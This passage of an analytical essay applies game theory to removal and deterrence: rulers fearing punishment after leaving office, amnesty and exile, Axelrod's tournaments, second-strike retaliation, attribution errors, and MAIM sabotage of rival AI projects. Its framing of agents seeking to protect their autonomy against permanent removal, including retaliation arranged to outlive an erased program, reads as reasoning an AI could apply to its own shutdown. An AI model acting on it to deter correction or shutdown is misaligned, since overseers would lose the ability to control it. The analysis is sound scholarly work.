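Political scientists have studied a similar fear in rulers who have imprisoned or killed opponents and would be at the opposition's mercy after leaving office. Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, found that only about 8% of leaders who left office in a regular manner, such as by losing an election, suffered exile, jail or death, compared with 80% of those who left in an irregular manner, such as a coup. Democratic Audit's *It’s distasteful* (2016) reports that among rulers deposed in sub-Saharan Africa since the end of the Cold War, 23% were forced into exile, about 8% were jailed and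 5% were killed.

Goemans argues that people who have just seized power have good reason to make it hard for the old ruler to mobilise support and return, so they may punish him out of caution rather than revenge. Even a ruler with few personal enemies can therefore be afraid to give up power.

The fear appears to change what rulers do while they are still in office. Goemans found in earlier work that the fate German and Russian leaders expected explains why they kept fighting the First World War after they realised they were losing. The chance of losing office did not explain this by itself. He also describes how Idi Amin, the ruler of Uganda, sent troops into Tanzania in 1978 to pursue mutineers from his own army. A war can occupy or kill officers who might otherwise stage a coup. In his data, international conflict barely affected a leader's risk of regular removal but significantly affected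 the risk of irregular removal, which usually ends badly for the leader.

Exile once gave rulers a safer way to give up power. A ruler's successors can break any promise to him as soon as they hold power, but they can't easily reach him in another country. In the illustration, a refuge limits the captor's loss if the freed agent turns hostile. If the refuge guarantees the captor a payoff of 1 instead of 0 in that case, the chance of retaliation the captor can tolerate rises from 1/3 to 1/2. If it guarantees 2, the captor can release its captive whatever the risk.

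International prosecution made losing power more dangerous for some rulers but not others, which makes it a useful test of how rulers respond to that danger. In 1998 states agreed to create the International Criminal Court, and Britain arrested Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former ruler. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Krcmaric 2018) compared rulers who had presided over atrocities with rulers who had not. The two groups used to go into exile at virtually identical rates, but since 1998 the culpable rulers have been about six times less likely to do so. Krcmaric's dissertation, *The Justice Dilemma* (2015), found that after 1998, but not before, civil conflicts lasted significantly longer when a culpable leader was in power. Other changes in world politics could have made exile less attractive to all rulers, but they would not obviously explain why the drop was limited to culpable ones.

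Chicago Policy Review's *Intermestic Dynamics of Power Transitions in Dictatorships* (2017) describes a model by Nalepa and Powell (not the Powell who wrote on commitment) that supports the same conclusion. They estimate that a culpable dictator has almost no chance of resigning when the court is strong.

Rebel leaders respond differently because they have to fear their own country's courts as well as foreign ones, and they used to bargain for an amnesty at home. *The Narrowing Path* (Kim, 2024) followed 452 rebel leaders and found that those responsible for serious crimes became more likely to flee as their home states became more closely bound to international justice. They also chose countries where prosecution was less likely. The same pressure therefore leads rulers to stay in power and rebels to go abroad, because both are avoiding the place where punishment has become harder to escape.

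### Amnesty, exile and a share of power

An amnesty is meant to reduce the chance of retaliation directly, but it is a promise that later governments and courts may not keep. El Salvador passed an amnesty law in 1993, but its supreme court later declared the law unconstitutional, as Fijalkowski recounts in *Amnesty*. Kim lists courts in Nepal, Sierra Leone and Argentina that also struck down amnesties for serious abuses. Victims may have welcomed these rulings, but a ruler who is deciding whether to step down may see them as a reason not to trust an amnesty.

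Amnesties have a mixed record. *How and When Amnesty during Conflict Affects Conflict Termination* counts 269 amnesties granted during conflicts between 1975 and 2011 and argues that their benefits are less certain than many self-described realists think. The political scientist Geoff Dancy likewise notes that fighting continued or resumed after many of them. This suggests that few fighters lay down their arms just because they are offered forgiveness. Amnesties may still be useful, though, since governments may offer them mainly in the wars that are hardest to end.

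A leader who goes into exile relies less on the successor's good faith, but the successor then has to trust the exiled leader. According to *I’ll Be Back?*, exiled leaders can destabilise the countries they left and increase conflict there. Of the 91 rebel leaders in Kim's data who went abroad, 75 still held their leadership positions in exile. One of them, the Afghan commander Hekmatyar, led his organisation from a distance for 22 years. If a refuge keeps the captor safe but still able to attack, the other side becomes the one with reason to fear.

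Sharing power is a more thorough remedy, because it changes what each side will later be able to do. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, use this idea to explain why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people who were likely to tax them. The elites faced unrest that might have become revolution. They could have offered the poor money, but the poor, like A, were strong only for the moment and had no assurance that the payments would continue once the danger passed. The vote gave them lasting influence over taxes and spending, so they no longer had to rely on the elite's word. Acemoglu and Robinson later corrected one of the paper's formal propositions, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on that correction.

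Their argument concerns the elite's promises to the poor, but a ruler who fears revenge could use the same device in reverse. He could hand over power in stages and keep enough at each stage, perhaps a block of seats or command of some troops, to deter retaliation. This would replace one large shift in power with a series of small ones, like the slow decline that A could tolerate. But the power that protects him from revenge might also let him take back control, so the people he has wronged must be strong enough to resist that and patient enough not to strike first. Many rulers do not try this even when it would leave everyone richer. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its account of work by Acemoglu, Robinson and their colleague Simon Johnson, says that institutions built to extract resources often persist because of this kind of commitment problem.

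Critics of amnesty worry less about whether it works than about whether it encourages others. If captors can expect a pardon whenever they let go, capture becomes less risky and more agents will try it. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Amnesty A Blessing in Disguise* (2020) accepts that amnesties can consolidate impunity and promote violence, but also finds that they can persuade dictators to give up power. Krcmaric's dissertation gives the worry some support. Leaders were about five times less likely to commit mass atrocities after 1998 than before, which he attributes to their wish to keep exile open. That figure compares two periods, so it is weaker evidence than his comparison of guilty and innocent rulers. But as Krcmaric (2018) argues in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, a threat that deters atrocities may also prolong the wars of leaders it failed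 to deter.

The best reply to the critics is that a pardon can require the captor to give back what it gained. Suppose, as in Table 1, that an agent gets 5 instead of 3 in the round in which it captures another. If it then releases the captive under a reliable amnesty and both return to 3 per round, it has gained 2 from the capture, and others will notice. But with a discount factor of 0.9, release is worth 30 to the captor from then on and continued control only 20, so it would give up as much as 10 to be able to release the captive safely. If it has to hand back between about 2.2 and 10 in the next round, it is still better off releasing the captive than keeping control, but it no longer gains from having made the capture.

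This works for stolen land or money, but payment cannot bring back the dead, and a ruler responsible for mass killing may have nothing to offer that survivors would accept. An amnesty that excluded the worst crimes could preserve some deterrence, but it would not reassure the rulers who, on Krcmaric's evidence, are most afraid to leave office.

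## Reciprocity, and what changes when removal is permanent

Agents that meet repeatedly can protect themselves without courts or amnesties, provided that the victim of an attack recovers in time to respond. Suppose A and B play the game in Table 1 in every round, and an agent that is removed gets 0 for that round, then regains all its options when the round ends. Each agent shows restraint until the other attacks, and after that it attacks in every round.

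If A never attacks, it gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − d). If A attacks, it gets 5 now and 1 in every later round. Restraint is at least as good when

3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d)

which simplifies to

d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

So two agents that both want to exploit each other will hold back, as long as each gives the next round at least half as much weight as the current one. B's threat is also credible, because once B expects A to attack in every round, attacking is B's best response. B doesn't need courage or a taste for revenge to carry it out.

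Permanent punishment is harsher than it has to be. Two rounds of mutual attack followed by peace are enough to deter an attack if d + d² ≥ 1, which means d must be at least about 0.62. A single round is never quite enough with these payoffs, because the attacker gains 2 today and loses only 2 tomorrow, and tomorrow's loss is discounted.

Restraint lasts only if the agents don't know which round will be their last. If they did, they would both attack in that round, since nobody could respond afterwards. Restraint in the round before couldn't prevent those attacks, so they would attack in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This is why it is often better to think of d partly as the chance that there will be another round.

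### What the folk theorem allows

The calculation above is a simple case of the folk theorem. Roughly, if the players are patient enough, an equilibrium can produce any average payoffs they could jointly reach, so long as each player gets more than it could guarantee itself. In Table 1 that guaranteed minimum is 1, because an agent that always attacks never gets less.

Repeated play makes restraint possible, which is sometimes taken as good news for cooperation, but it doesn't select restraint over the alternatives. The theorem also permits some very bad equilibria. Mutual attack in every round is still one of them, and others are lopsided. Suppose A attacks B in every second round, B always shows restraint, and any departure from this pattern leads to mutual attack forever. With d at 0.9, B can expect about 14.2 if it submits to the next attack and only 10 if it fights back, so it submits.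 A averages 4 per round and B averages 1.5. B loses its agency half the time, and the threat of retaliation keeps it in that position.

### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited specialists to submit computer programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of Table 1. He wanted to find out which policies do well against a variety of opponents. Each of the 14 entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015, *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*). In a 200-round game, two programs that always showed restraint would score 600 points each, and two that always attacked would score 200 each. Axelrod ran the whole competition five times to make the scores more reliable, according to *Evolutionary games on graphs*.

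Tit-for-tat won with an average of 504 points and was also the simplest entry. It shows restraint in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. In any single match, it can never score more than its opponent.

Axelrod then held a second tournament with 63 programs. The entrants knew the results of the first tournament but not how long a match would last. Tit-for-tat won again. Axelrod attributed its success to four qualities: it never attacks first, it retaliates at once, it forgives as soon as the opponent stops, and opponents can easily work out what it is doing.

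Forgiveness weakens deterrence somewhat. An agent that attacks a tit-for-tat player once, then shows restraint while that player retaliates, gains 2 in the first round and loses 3 in the second. It is deterred only if 3d ≥ 2, so d must be at least 2/3, compared with 1/2 when the punishment is permanent.

Later critics have asked how much the result depended on Axelrod's tournament design. Rapoport and colleagues took the scores from the first tournament and split the 15 programs into three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final. Across all 756,756 possible groupings, tit-for-tat won only 11% of the finals, while another program won 30%. They also point out that tit-for-tat would have come last if Axelrod had counted wins instead of points. The objection about wins seems weak here, because an agent choosing between restraint and removal wants a good outcome for itself and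 doesn't need to beat anyone.

Their point about payoffs is more serious. In an older series of experiments, cooperation rates ranged from 26.8% to 77.4% across seven versions of the game. The rate was lowest in a version where a lone attacker gained 50, the victim lost 50, and peace earned each player only 1. Rapoport and colleagues suspect that tit-for-tat would not win a tournament with stakes like these or higher. One attack could wipe out everything it had earned in a long peace, and removal may well be such an attack.

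The second tournament's result has held up better. Knight, Campbell and colleagues got the surviving 1980s code running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times (*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, 2025). Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs and Otto Borufsen's more elaborate variant of it won 31%, so Axelrod's result was likely but took some luck. The other entries also suited tit-for-tat, because many entrants had designed their programs to cooperate with programs like it, and the average program cooperated 75% of the time.

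Tit-for-tat does much worse against a wider range of opponents. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* reports that it never came first in 50,000 repetitions of a tournament with 176 strategies. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran about 45,600 tournaments with fields drawn from 195 strategies and found no strategy that did well in all of them. Many of the best had been trained by machine learning. Earlier work found that these trained strategies settle into mutual cooperation with strong opponents and exploit weak ones.

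Glynatsi and colleagues therefore keep Axelrod's advice to respond to both restraint and attack and, when matches are long and nobody makes mistakes, not to attack first. They drop the rest, recommending a little envy and saying that it is fine to be clever. For an agent that hopes others will respect its autonomy, the lesson is mostly about retaliation. Restraint from a capable opponent seems to depend on the opponent finding out that attacks get a response, and an agent that never responds can expect to be exploited.

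### One mistake between two retaliators

A single mistake can leave two tit-for-tat players taking turns attacking each other. Suppose A and B have been at peace for years when A attacks by mistake, perhaps because of a faulty alarm. In the next round, B copies the attack while A copies B's earlier restraint. In the round after that, A copies B's attack and B copies A's restraint. The pattern then repeats. Each player gets 5 when attacking and 0 when attacked, an average of 2.5 per round instead of the 3 each got from mutual restraint.

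A second mistake can make things better or worse. If the agent whose turn it is to attack holds back by accident, peace returns. If the agent whose turn it is to hold back attacks by accident, both attack from then on and get 1 each, until yet another mistake turns mutual attack back into alternating attacks. If mistakes are rare but keep happening, and are equally likely on either side, the agents spend a quarter of their time at peace, a quarter in mutual attack and half taking turns. Their long-run average is

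(3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25

This figure does not depend on how rare the mistakes are. Fewer mistakes start fewer feuds, but each feud lasts longer because only another mistake can end it. Agents that almost never make mistakes may still enjoy a very long peace before the first feud begins.

When Knight and colleagues reran Axelrod's second tournament with a 1% chance that any move would be reversed, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%. Borufsen's program, which has a built-in way to escape alternating attacks, finished tenth, still ahead of tit-for-tat. Knight and colleagues admit that the comparison is slightly unfair, because the original entrants might have written more forgiving programs if they had known about the errors.

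The usual repair is generous tit-for-tat, which answers restraint with restraint but sometimes lets an attack go unpunished. The mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund worked out how often it can do so without making attacks worthwhile. Let g be the chance of forgiving an attack. An opponent that attacks in every round gets 5 when it is forgiven and 1 when it isn't, an average of 1 + 4g. This must not exceed the 3 it could get from peace, so g can be at most 1/2. An opponent that attacks once and then accepts its punishment without retaliating gains 2, and loses 3 with probability 1 − g. To deter it, 3(1 − g) has to be at least 2, so g can be at most 1/3. Both limits must hold, so generous tit-for-tat forgives one attack in three.

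When two such players fall into a feud by accident, they retaliate twice on average before one of them forgives an attack and peace returns. But the limit of 1/3 assumes very patient opponents. If d is 0.9, punishment counts for less because it comes a round later, so an agent can forgive only about one attack in four without inviting more.

Generosity does an agent little harm even when nobody makes mistakes. Knight and colleagues added a set of newer strategies to those in Axelrod's tournament and found that the version of tit-for-tat that forgives a third of attacks finished third, just ahead of tit-for-tat itself. But Glynatsi and colleagues found that generosity helps mainly where errors are common and is a handicap in short matches. An agent gains little from restoring good relations with an attacker it may not deal with for much longer.

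### Extortion

A player can also use conditional retaliation to take more than its share. In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson described zero-determinant strategies, which look only at the previous round and yet force a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs. The extortionate ones make sure that the extorter's gain over the mutual-attack payoff is some multiple of its opponent's gain. With a multiple of 3 and the payoffs of Table 1,

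A's average − 1 = 3 × (B's average − 1)

Under one strategy that does this, A shows restraint with probability 11/13 after mutual restraint, 1/2 after B alone attacks, 7/26 after A alone attacks, and 0 after mutual attack. If B always shows restraint, A attacks in 4 of every 11 rounds on average, and the average payoffs are about 3.73 for A and 1.91 for B. B cannot do better by resisting, because anything that lowers A's average also lowers B's. This resembles the lopsided bargain in which B submits to regular attacks because fighting back is worse.

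Extortion has a weakness, though. If B attacks in every round, both end up with 1, and A loses three times as much as B does. A stubborn victim might therefore outlast the extorter, and two extorters who meet gain nothing from each other. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that extortionate strategies rarely do well in tournaments because they try to exploit everyone and can't return to cooperation with an opponent strong enough to refuse. A generous zero-determinant strategy, which forgives some attacks, came first in Knight and colleagues' expanded version of Axelrod's field of strategies.

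### When the victim cannot answer

All these policies need a victim that comes back. Suppose instead that a single attack in Table 1 removes the victim permanently, and the attacker goes on getting 5 in every round. Nobody is left to punish it, so the rounds of mutual attack that made the first attack unprofitable never arrive. The remover gains 2 per round for ever compared with peace, which is worth 2/(1 − d). If it also has to pay a one-off cost K, such as damage suffered in the attack, that cost deters it only when

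K ≥ 2/(1 − d)

At d = 0.5 the loss has to be at least 4, and at d = 0.9 it has to be at least 20. Patience made attack less attractive when removal was temporary, but makes it more attractive when removal is permanent. Table 3 compares the two cases, leaving out any one-off loss.

Table 3: net gain from attacking a restrained opponent (illustration)

| Discount factor | Victim recovers and retaliates for ever | Victim never recovers |
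|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.75 | −4 | 8 |
| 0.9 | −16 | 20 |

Long captivity has some of the same effect. Suppose A can hold B for n rounds, getting 5 in each, before B recovers and attacks in every round thereafter. A gains 2 per round during the captivity and loses 2 per round after it. Restraint is at least as good for A only when

dⁿ ≥ 1/2

With d at 0.9, B's eventual revenge deters a captivity of six rounds but not one of seven. With d at 0.99, it deters a captivity of up to 68 rounds. Patience therefore still helps a victim that will eventually recover, but no discount factor below 1 is high enough if the victim never will. Deterring permanent removal requires something else, such as retaliation that the victim arranged beforehand or the reaction of third parties.

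The reversal also depends on the remover being better off alone. Suppose it gets 5 in the round of the attack and x in every later round. Restraint is at least as good as attacking when x ≤ 5 − 2/d, a threshold of 1 at d = 0.5 and about 2.8 at d = 0.9. If losing a useful trading partner leaves the remover with, say, 2.5 per round, an impatient agent attacks and a patient one doesn't, just as when removal was temporary. Whether patience is dangerous therefore depends on how the remover would fare without the victim, and an agent that has never had to do without it could easily get this wrong.

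Fear also gives patient agents a reason to attack, even if they like peace best. Suppose the payoffs are those in Table 2, and A can safely remove B now and get 2 in every round. If A keeps the peace instead, there is some chance each round that B will permanently remove A. With d at 0.5, A prefers peace as long as that chance is no more than 20% per round. With d at 0.9, the limit falls to just under 5%, because a patient agent has many more rounds ahead that it cares about, and B might attack in any of them.

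### How a longer future can encourage war

In *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, the economists Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) argue that war can be the better choice in the long run even when settling would leave both sides better off today. If gains today make an agent stronger tomorrow, the rewards of winning compound, and an agent that settles gives up its chance of a permanent advantage.

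*Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) gives a simple version of the argument and tests it. In each round, two equally strong agents compete for a prize of fixed size. They can't make binding agreements to disarm, so both must keep paying for arms even while they share the prize in peace. A fight destroys part of one round's prize and eliminates the loser. The winner then takes the whole prize in every later round and no longer needs arms.

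Unlike Fearon's declining state, neither agent here is losing ground, and nothing limits what one can pay the other to keep the peace. As in Powell's case of costly deterrence, they fight to be rid of the cost of guarding against each other. If D is what a fight destroys and E is what the two spend on arms per round, conflict is the better choice when

d > D/(E + D)

In the experiment, the prize was 100 points, each agent used 30 on arms per round, and a fight destroyed 30. A fight therefore wasted 30 points once but saved the two agents' combined 60 in every later round, so the limit is 30/(60 + 30), or 1/3.

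McBride and Skaperdas recruited 72 students for three sessions. In each match, two students chose between "split" and "flip", neutral words for settlement and conflict. If both chose to split, each got 20 points per round. If either chose to flip, the computer picked a winner at random. The winner got 40 points in the first round and 100 in every later one, while the loser lost 30 points in the first round and got nothing in later rounds. The chance of another round was 0, 0.5 or 0.75, and the students knew it before choosing. On average, settlement earned each student 20 points and conflict 5 when the chance was 0, compared with 40 and 55 when it was 0.5, and 80 and 155 when it was 0.75.

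The students chose conflict 27% of the time when there was no chance of another round, 63% when the chance was 0.5, and 66% when it was 0.75. One student was enough to start a fight, so peace survived only when everyone in a match chose it. This happened in 51% of the one-round matches, but in only 13% and 8% of the longer ones. The small difference between the 0.5 and 0.75 results could be due to chance. Some students may have avoided a gamble that was better on average because it could leave them with a loss.

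The economist Pedro Dal Bó had used the same three probabilities in 2005 with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where nobody could eliminate anybody, and had found that a longer future led to more cooperation. McBride and Skaperdas chose the probabilities to allow this comparison, and found the opposite effect in their game, where the loser could not come back.

However, the experiment was quite simple. Each student made a single choice for the whole match, so they couldn't build trust or change their minds, and elimination only meant that a student stopped earning points. Most people followed this incentive when it was put plainly in front of them, but the experiment doesn't show how often they would act on it against a real rival, where conscience and doubt about the odds would also matter. Also, 27% chose conflict even when it lost them points on average, which suggests that confusion or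 a liking for gambles accounts for part of the fighting.

In theory, the effect is stronger when the agents choose their own level of arms. If a fight destroys half of one round's prize, raising d from 0.9 to 0.95 more than doubles the value of what they are fighting over. Both then arm more heavily, so keeping the peace uses up more resources. But *The Costs of Conflict*, which builds on McBride and Skaperdas's experiment, adds that cooperation becomes more likely if better-armed agents also do more damage when they fight, which seems realistic.

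McBride and Skaperdas think patient agents can still avoid fighting. The more an agent values the future, the more it would also gain from courts and other institutions that could enforce a promise to disarm, and the more it should be willing to spend on building them. But these institutions take a long time to build, and in the meantime each agent still has to pay for its guards and can still attack.

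## Deterring removal by retaliation that survives it

An agent that fears permanent removal, and that courts or treaties cannot yet protect, can arrange for retaliation that does not depend on its own survival. Military planners call the ability to retaliate after an attack a second-strike capability. One way to get it is to hide or scatter weapons so that no single attack can destroy them all, as states do with missile submarines. Another is to hand control of the weapons to others. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Gregory Kavka (1978) mentions people who badly want to punish the attack and machines programmed to retaliate automatically.

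Suppose A, with the payoffs of Table 1, is thinking of removing B for good. With probability q, B's surviving forces retaliate and reduce A's payoff to 0. Otherwise A gets 5. As an illustration, removal is no better for A than mutual restraint when

5(1 − q) ≤ 3

so q must be at least 0.4. B's forces can therefore be quite unreliable. If B has five hiding places, each with a separate 10% chance of escaping the attack, and the weapons in any one of them could ruin A, then something survives about 41% of the time.

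This limit is the same for patient and impatient attackers if the ruin is permanent. A patient attacker values the future gains from removal more, but it also has more to lose. If retaliation instead takes only one round's payoff from A, and A's discount factor is 0.9, A can expect 45 from removal and 30 from peace, so it attacks even when retaliation is certain.

The weapons must survive, and whoever controls them must blame the right agent and then retaliate. If the chances of these three things are 80%, 80% and 60%, q is only 0.384 and A attacks. A must also believe that the weapons exist, but B can't show them to A without revealing where they are. In *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) found that a defender can sometimes deter an attacker with imprecise signals about its power to retaliate.

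### Why an attacker might not believe the threat

Suppose A has removed B, and a submarine crew loyal to B could still ruin A. Retaliation won't bring B back, and it may kill the crew or many of A's innocent subjects. If the crew consider only what their choice can still change, they hold their fire. A can predict this, so it expects a payoff of 5 and attacks. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction, because it starts with the last choice and works back to the first. A victim that recovers and plays again doesn't have this problem, since attacking an attacker is already its best response.

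Kavka describes a nation in much the same position. It thinks only the threat of nuclear retaliation will stop its rival, and it doesn't dare to bluff because leaks or spies might expose the bluff. But it knows that retaliating after its own destruction would kill millions of innocent people, set back the world's recovery and perhaps produce enough fallout to end the human race. So it has excellent reasons to intend to retaliate, but also excellent reasons not to do it.

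### Making the threat believable

Schelling's answer in *The Strategy of Conflict* was a threat that leaves something to chance. B can create a situation, for instance by putting its forces on alert, in which an accident or a panicking officer might start a war that nobody wanted. B then doesn't have to claim that it would calmly choose disaster. A small risk can be enough to deter a small offence. For example, if A could raise its payoff from 3 to 3.3 by taking over some of B's affairs, a 9% risk of ruin would deter it. B might well run that risk even though it would never choose certain ruin. Both sides face real danger, though, and if A tests B eight times at that level of risk, disaster is more likely than not.

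An automatic system retaliates without anyone having to decide to, so A gains nothing from guessing what a crew would do. But B has to tell A about the system beforehand and convince A that nobody can switch it off at the last moment. If that is true, nobody can stop the system when it goes off by mistake either.

B can also stake its reputation on the threat, which would give it a reason to carry the threat out. This works well for an agent that expects to survive in some form, such as a state that might lose a province. A permanently removed agent has no later dealings that a reputation could help, so retaliation has to benefit somebody who outlives it.

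### Can it be rational to carry out a useless threat?

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that a rational agent could make a credible threat without any of these devices. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, explains that Gauthier used cases in which an agent does best by intending an action but not by performing it. Gauthier argued that the intention is rational in such cases, and therefore so is the action. If he is right, the submarine crew can rationally retaliate, and A has reason to fear them.

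Kavka's toxin puzzle, which Gauthier (1994) discusses in *Assure and Threaten*, illustrates the disagreement. A rich scholar will put a million dollars in someone's bank account at midnight if he believes that this person sincerely intends to drink a toxin in the morning. The toxin causes a day's misery but no lasting harm, and the scholar is very good at judging intentions. Kavka thinks that drinking it would be irrational, because by morning the money has either arrived or not. Gauthier replies that anyone who expected to reason like this in the morning couldn't form the intention at night and so wouldn't get the money. He adds that it would be worth spending an unpleasant night strapped to a machine that forces the toxin down at eight o'clock, if the scholar accepted that as proof. Deciding to drink it gets the same result without the night on the machine.

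Kavka himself thinks it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. But he thinks a rational and good person can't form such an intention just by resolving to, because they know they would have conclusive reasons not to act on it. They would first have to change their own values, perhaps through a programme of re-education, until they cared more about revenge than about protecting innocent people. Kavka calls this corrupting oneself and concludes that it could sometimes be morally right.

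David Lewis sides with Kavka in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984). He argues that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so the first can be right and the second wrong. Dworkin, in *Nuclear Intentions* (1985), is closer to Gauthier and holds that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification. Lewis is probably right that the two acts should be judged separately, but this doesn't help B much, because if A knows that the submarine crew agree with Lewis, it has nothing to fear from them unless they have already changed themselves in the way Kavka describes.

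By 1994 Gauthier had come to doubt his own defence of deterrence. He compares a promise and a threat between neighbouring farmers. In the first case, one farmer gets help with his harvest by promising to help with the other's later. Keeping the promise takes work, but he is still better off than if he had never made it. In the second, he threatens to stop maintaining a shared lane unless his neighbour keeps doing his share. If the neighbour ignores the threat and the farmer carries it out, the farmer has no usable lane and is worse off than if he had never made the threat. Gauthier's new rule is that keeping a commitment is rational only if the agent expects to do better than if it had made no commitment, which is often true of promises but not of ordinary threats.

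Gauthier suggests that this limit may come from looking at threats one at a time. A firm may have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts its prices, even though retaliating would sometimes leave it worse off. An agent facing permanent removal would carry out such a policy only once, and whether the policy was worth having would depend on how long it had deterred removal.

Lewis's practical answer is perhaps more useful than either theory. He thinks nobody could know, after a nuclear attack, that retaliation would be useless, because the commander would not know how much of the country was left or how many weapons the enemy still had. A counterattack might destroy those weapons or stop the war, so launching one could be reasonable. Lewis thinks the prospect of even this limited counterattack is frightening enough to deter an attack. The argument is convincing for a large country,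 but less so for a single agent. If an attacker has plainly erased every copy of a computer program, whoever might avenge it knows there is nothing left to save.

### False alarms and wrong suspects

Retaliation deters an agent only to the extent that attacking makes retaliation more likely. Suppose that B ruins A by mistake with probability f even when A shows restraint. As an illustration, restraint is then worth 3(1 − f) to A, so deterrence requires

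q ≥ 0.4 + 0.6f

If the chance of mistaken retaliation, f, is 10%, q must be at least 0.46. A more sensitive trigger helps only if it raises q by more than 0.6 times the increase in f.

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, study false alarms, missed attacks and mistakes about who attacked. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetence or internal sabotage. In 1998 the United States Department of Defense attributed intrusions into military networks to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

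In their model, several potential attackers face one defender, who sees imperfect evidence of whether an attack occurred and who was responsible. The defender retaliates against a suspect if the benefit of punishing a guilty one exceeds the expected loss from punishing an innocent one. Each attacker strikes if its gain exceeds the extra punishment it expects from striking.

When a victim can't be sure who attacked it, one attacker's aggression can make it safer for unrelated attackers to strike. Suppose that either A or C might have attacked B, and that the evidence identifies the true attacker three times in four. If both attack equally often, evidence against A makes it 75% likely that A is guilty. If C starts attacking three times as often as A, the same evidence makes A's guilt only 50% likely. If B retaliates only when it is at least 60% sure, it no longer retaliates against A, so A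 can attack more freely. Wolitzky told MIT News that if America always retaliated against Russia and China, North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity. Some attackers deliberately make others look guilty. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics.

Better evidence usually strengthens deterrence, but Baliga and colleagues show that it can also weaken it. Suppose a defender needs to be 70% sure of a suspect's guilt before she retaliates, and her evidence makes her 80% sure, so she retaliates. Investigating further would make her certain half the time and leave her only 60% sure the other half. If she investigates, she lets off three in eight of the guilty attackers she would otherwise have punished. She can avoid this by committing to a plan in advance. The best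 plan is to retaliate more harshly only after some attacks. It may require less retaliation when the evidence is especially ambiguous, and the extra retaliation should fall on the attackers who are easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive.

### Agents with nothing to lose

A threat of ruin has little effect on an agent that already expects ruin. If A expects only 1 from restraint, perhaps because B treats it badly, q has to be at least 0.8 to deter it. If A expects 0, even certain retaliation gives it no reason to hold back. B can cause this problem by frightening A so much that A expects ruin even if it holds back. To deter A, B has to convince it both that an attack will be punished and that restraint will leave it better off.

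An attacker can also reach this point partway through an attack. Suppose B's forces will ruin A for any removal, however mild. Once A has locked B up, it faces no additional punishment for killing B, and killing B might prevent an order to retaliate. Economists use the term marginal deterrence for discouraging an offender from going on to do something worse, and a single maximum penalty destroys it. B would do better to threaten milder retaliation for less serious acts. Retaliation that is sure to follow confinement and would cut A's payoff to 2.5 is enough to deter it, since peace is worth 3. If A confines B anyway, it still has 2.5 to lose by killing B.

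### Weapons that could also strike first

Retaliatory weapons can make deterrence fail if they are also useful for a surprise attack. With the payoffs of Table 2, A keeps the peace if it thinks the chance that B will attack is below 50%. If B's surviving forces had a 40% chance of ruining A after A attacked a peaceful B, that threshold would rise to about 64%. But if B's new weapons also raised A's estimate of the chance that B will attack from 40% to 70%, A would strike first, although it would have kept the peace if B had never bought them. This is a version of the security dilemma. Baliga and colleagues cite Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2010), who found that arms can increase the incentive to pre-empt faster than they strengthen deterrence.

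The safest retaliatory force would be hard to destroy but poor at destroying the other side's weapons. This poses some difficulty for Lewis, whose example of useful retaliation is a strike on the enemy's unfired missiles. Weapons that can destroy missiles after an attack can also destroy them before one, so a force suited to the most defensible kind of retaliation may also alarm the other side the most.

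Defences can have a similar effect. If A would face retaliation 60% of the time and builds a shield that stops it half the time, q falls to 0.3, which is too low to deter A. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted missile defences that might undermine nuclear deterrence in this way.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply deterrence to a race to build AI that far exceeds human abilities. They argue that a state would see a rival's attempt to build such a system as a threat to its own survival, whether or not the rival kept control of it. The state would therefore disable the project instead of waiting, and states that expected this would hold back. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes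 possible escalating sabotage, from cyberattacks and corrupting the rival's AI models to destroying data centres or the supply of chips. States might escalate in this way, or the threat alone might persuade them to avoid provocative projects.

MAIM differs from a second strike because it threatens preventive removal. A state that sabotages a project stops something it fears, so it has a reason to carry out the threat even if deterrence has failed. But sabotage must come before the rival's AI is strong enough to prevent it, whereas a submarine can retaliate after an attack. States would have to detect dangerous projects early, be able to disable them, and make clear which projects they would tolerate. The target would also have to accept its loss without starting a war. Keeping sabotage secret makes deterrence harder, because a state that blames faulty parts for its failures, as Iran did,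 doesn't learn that anyone has threatened it.

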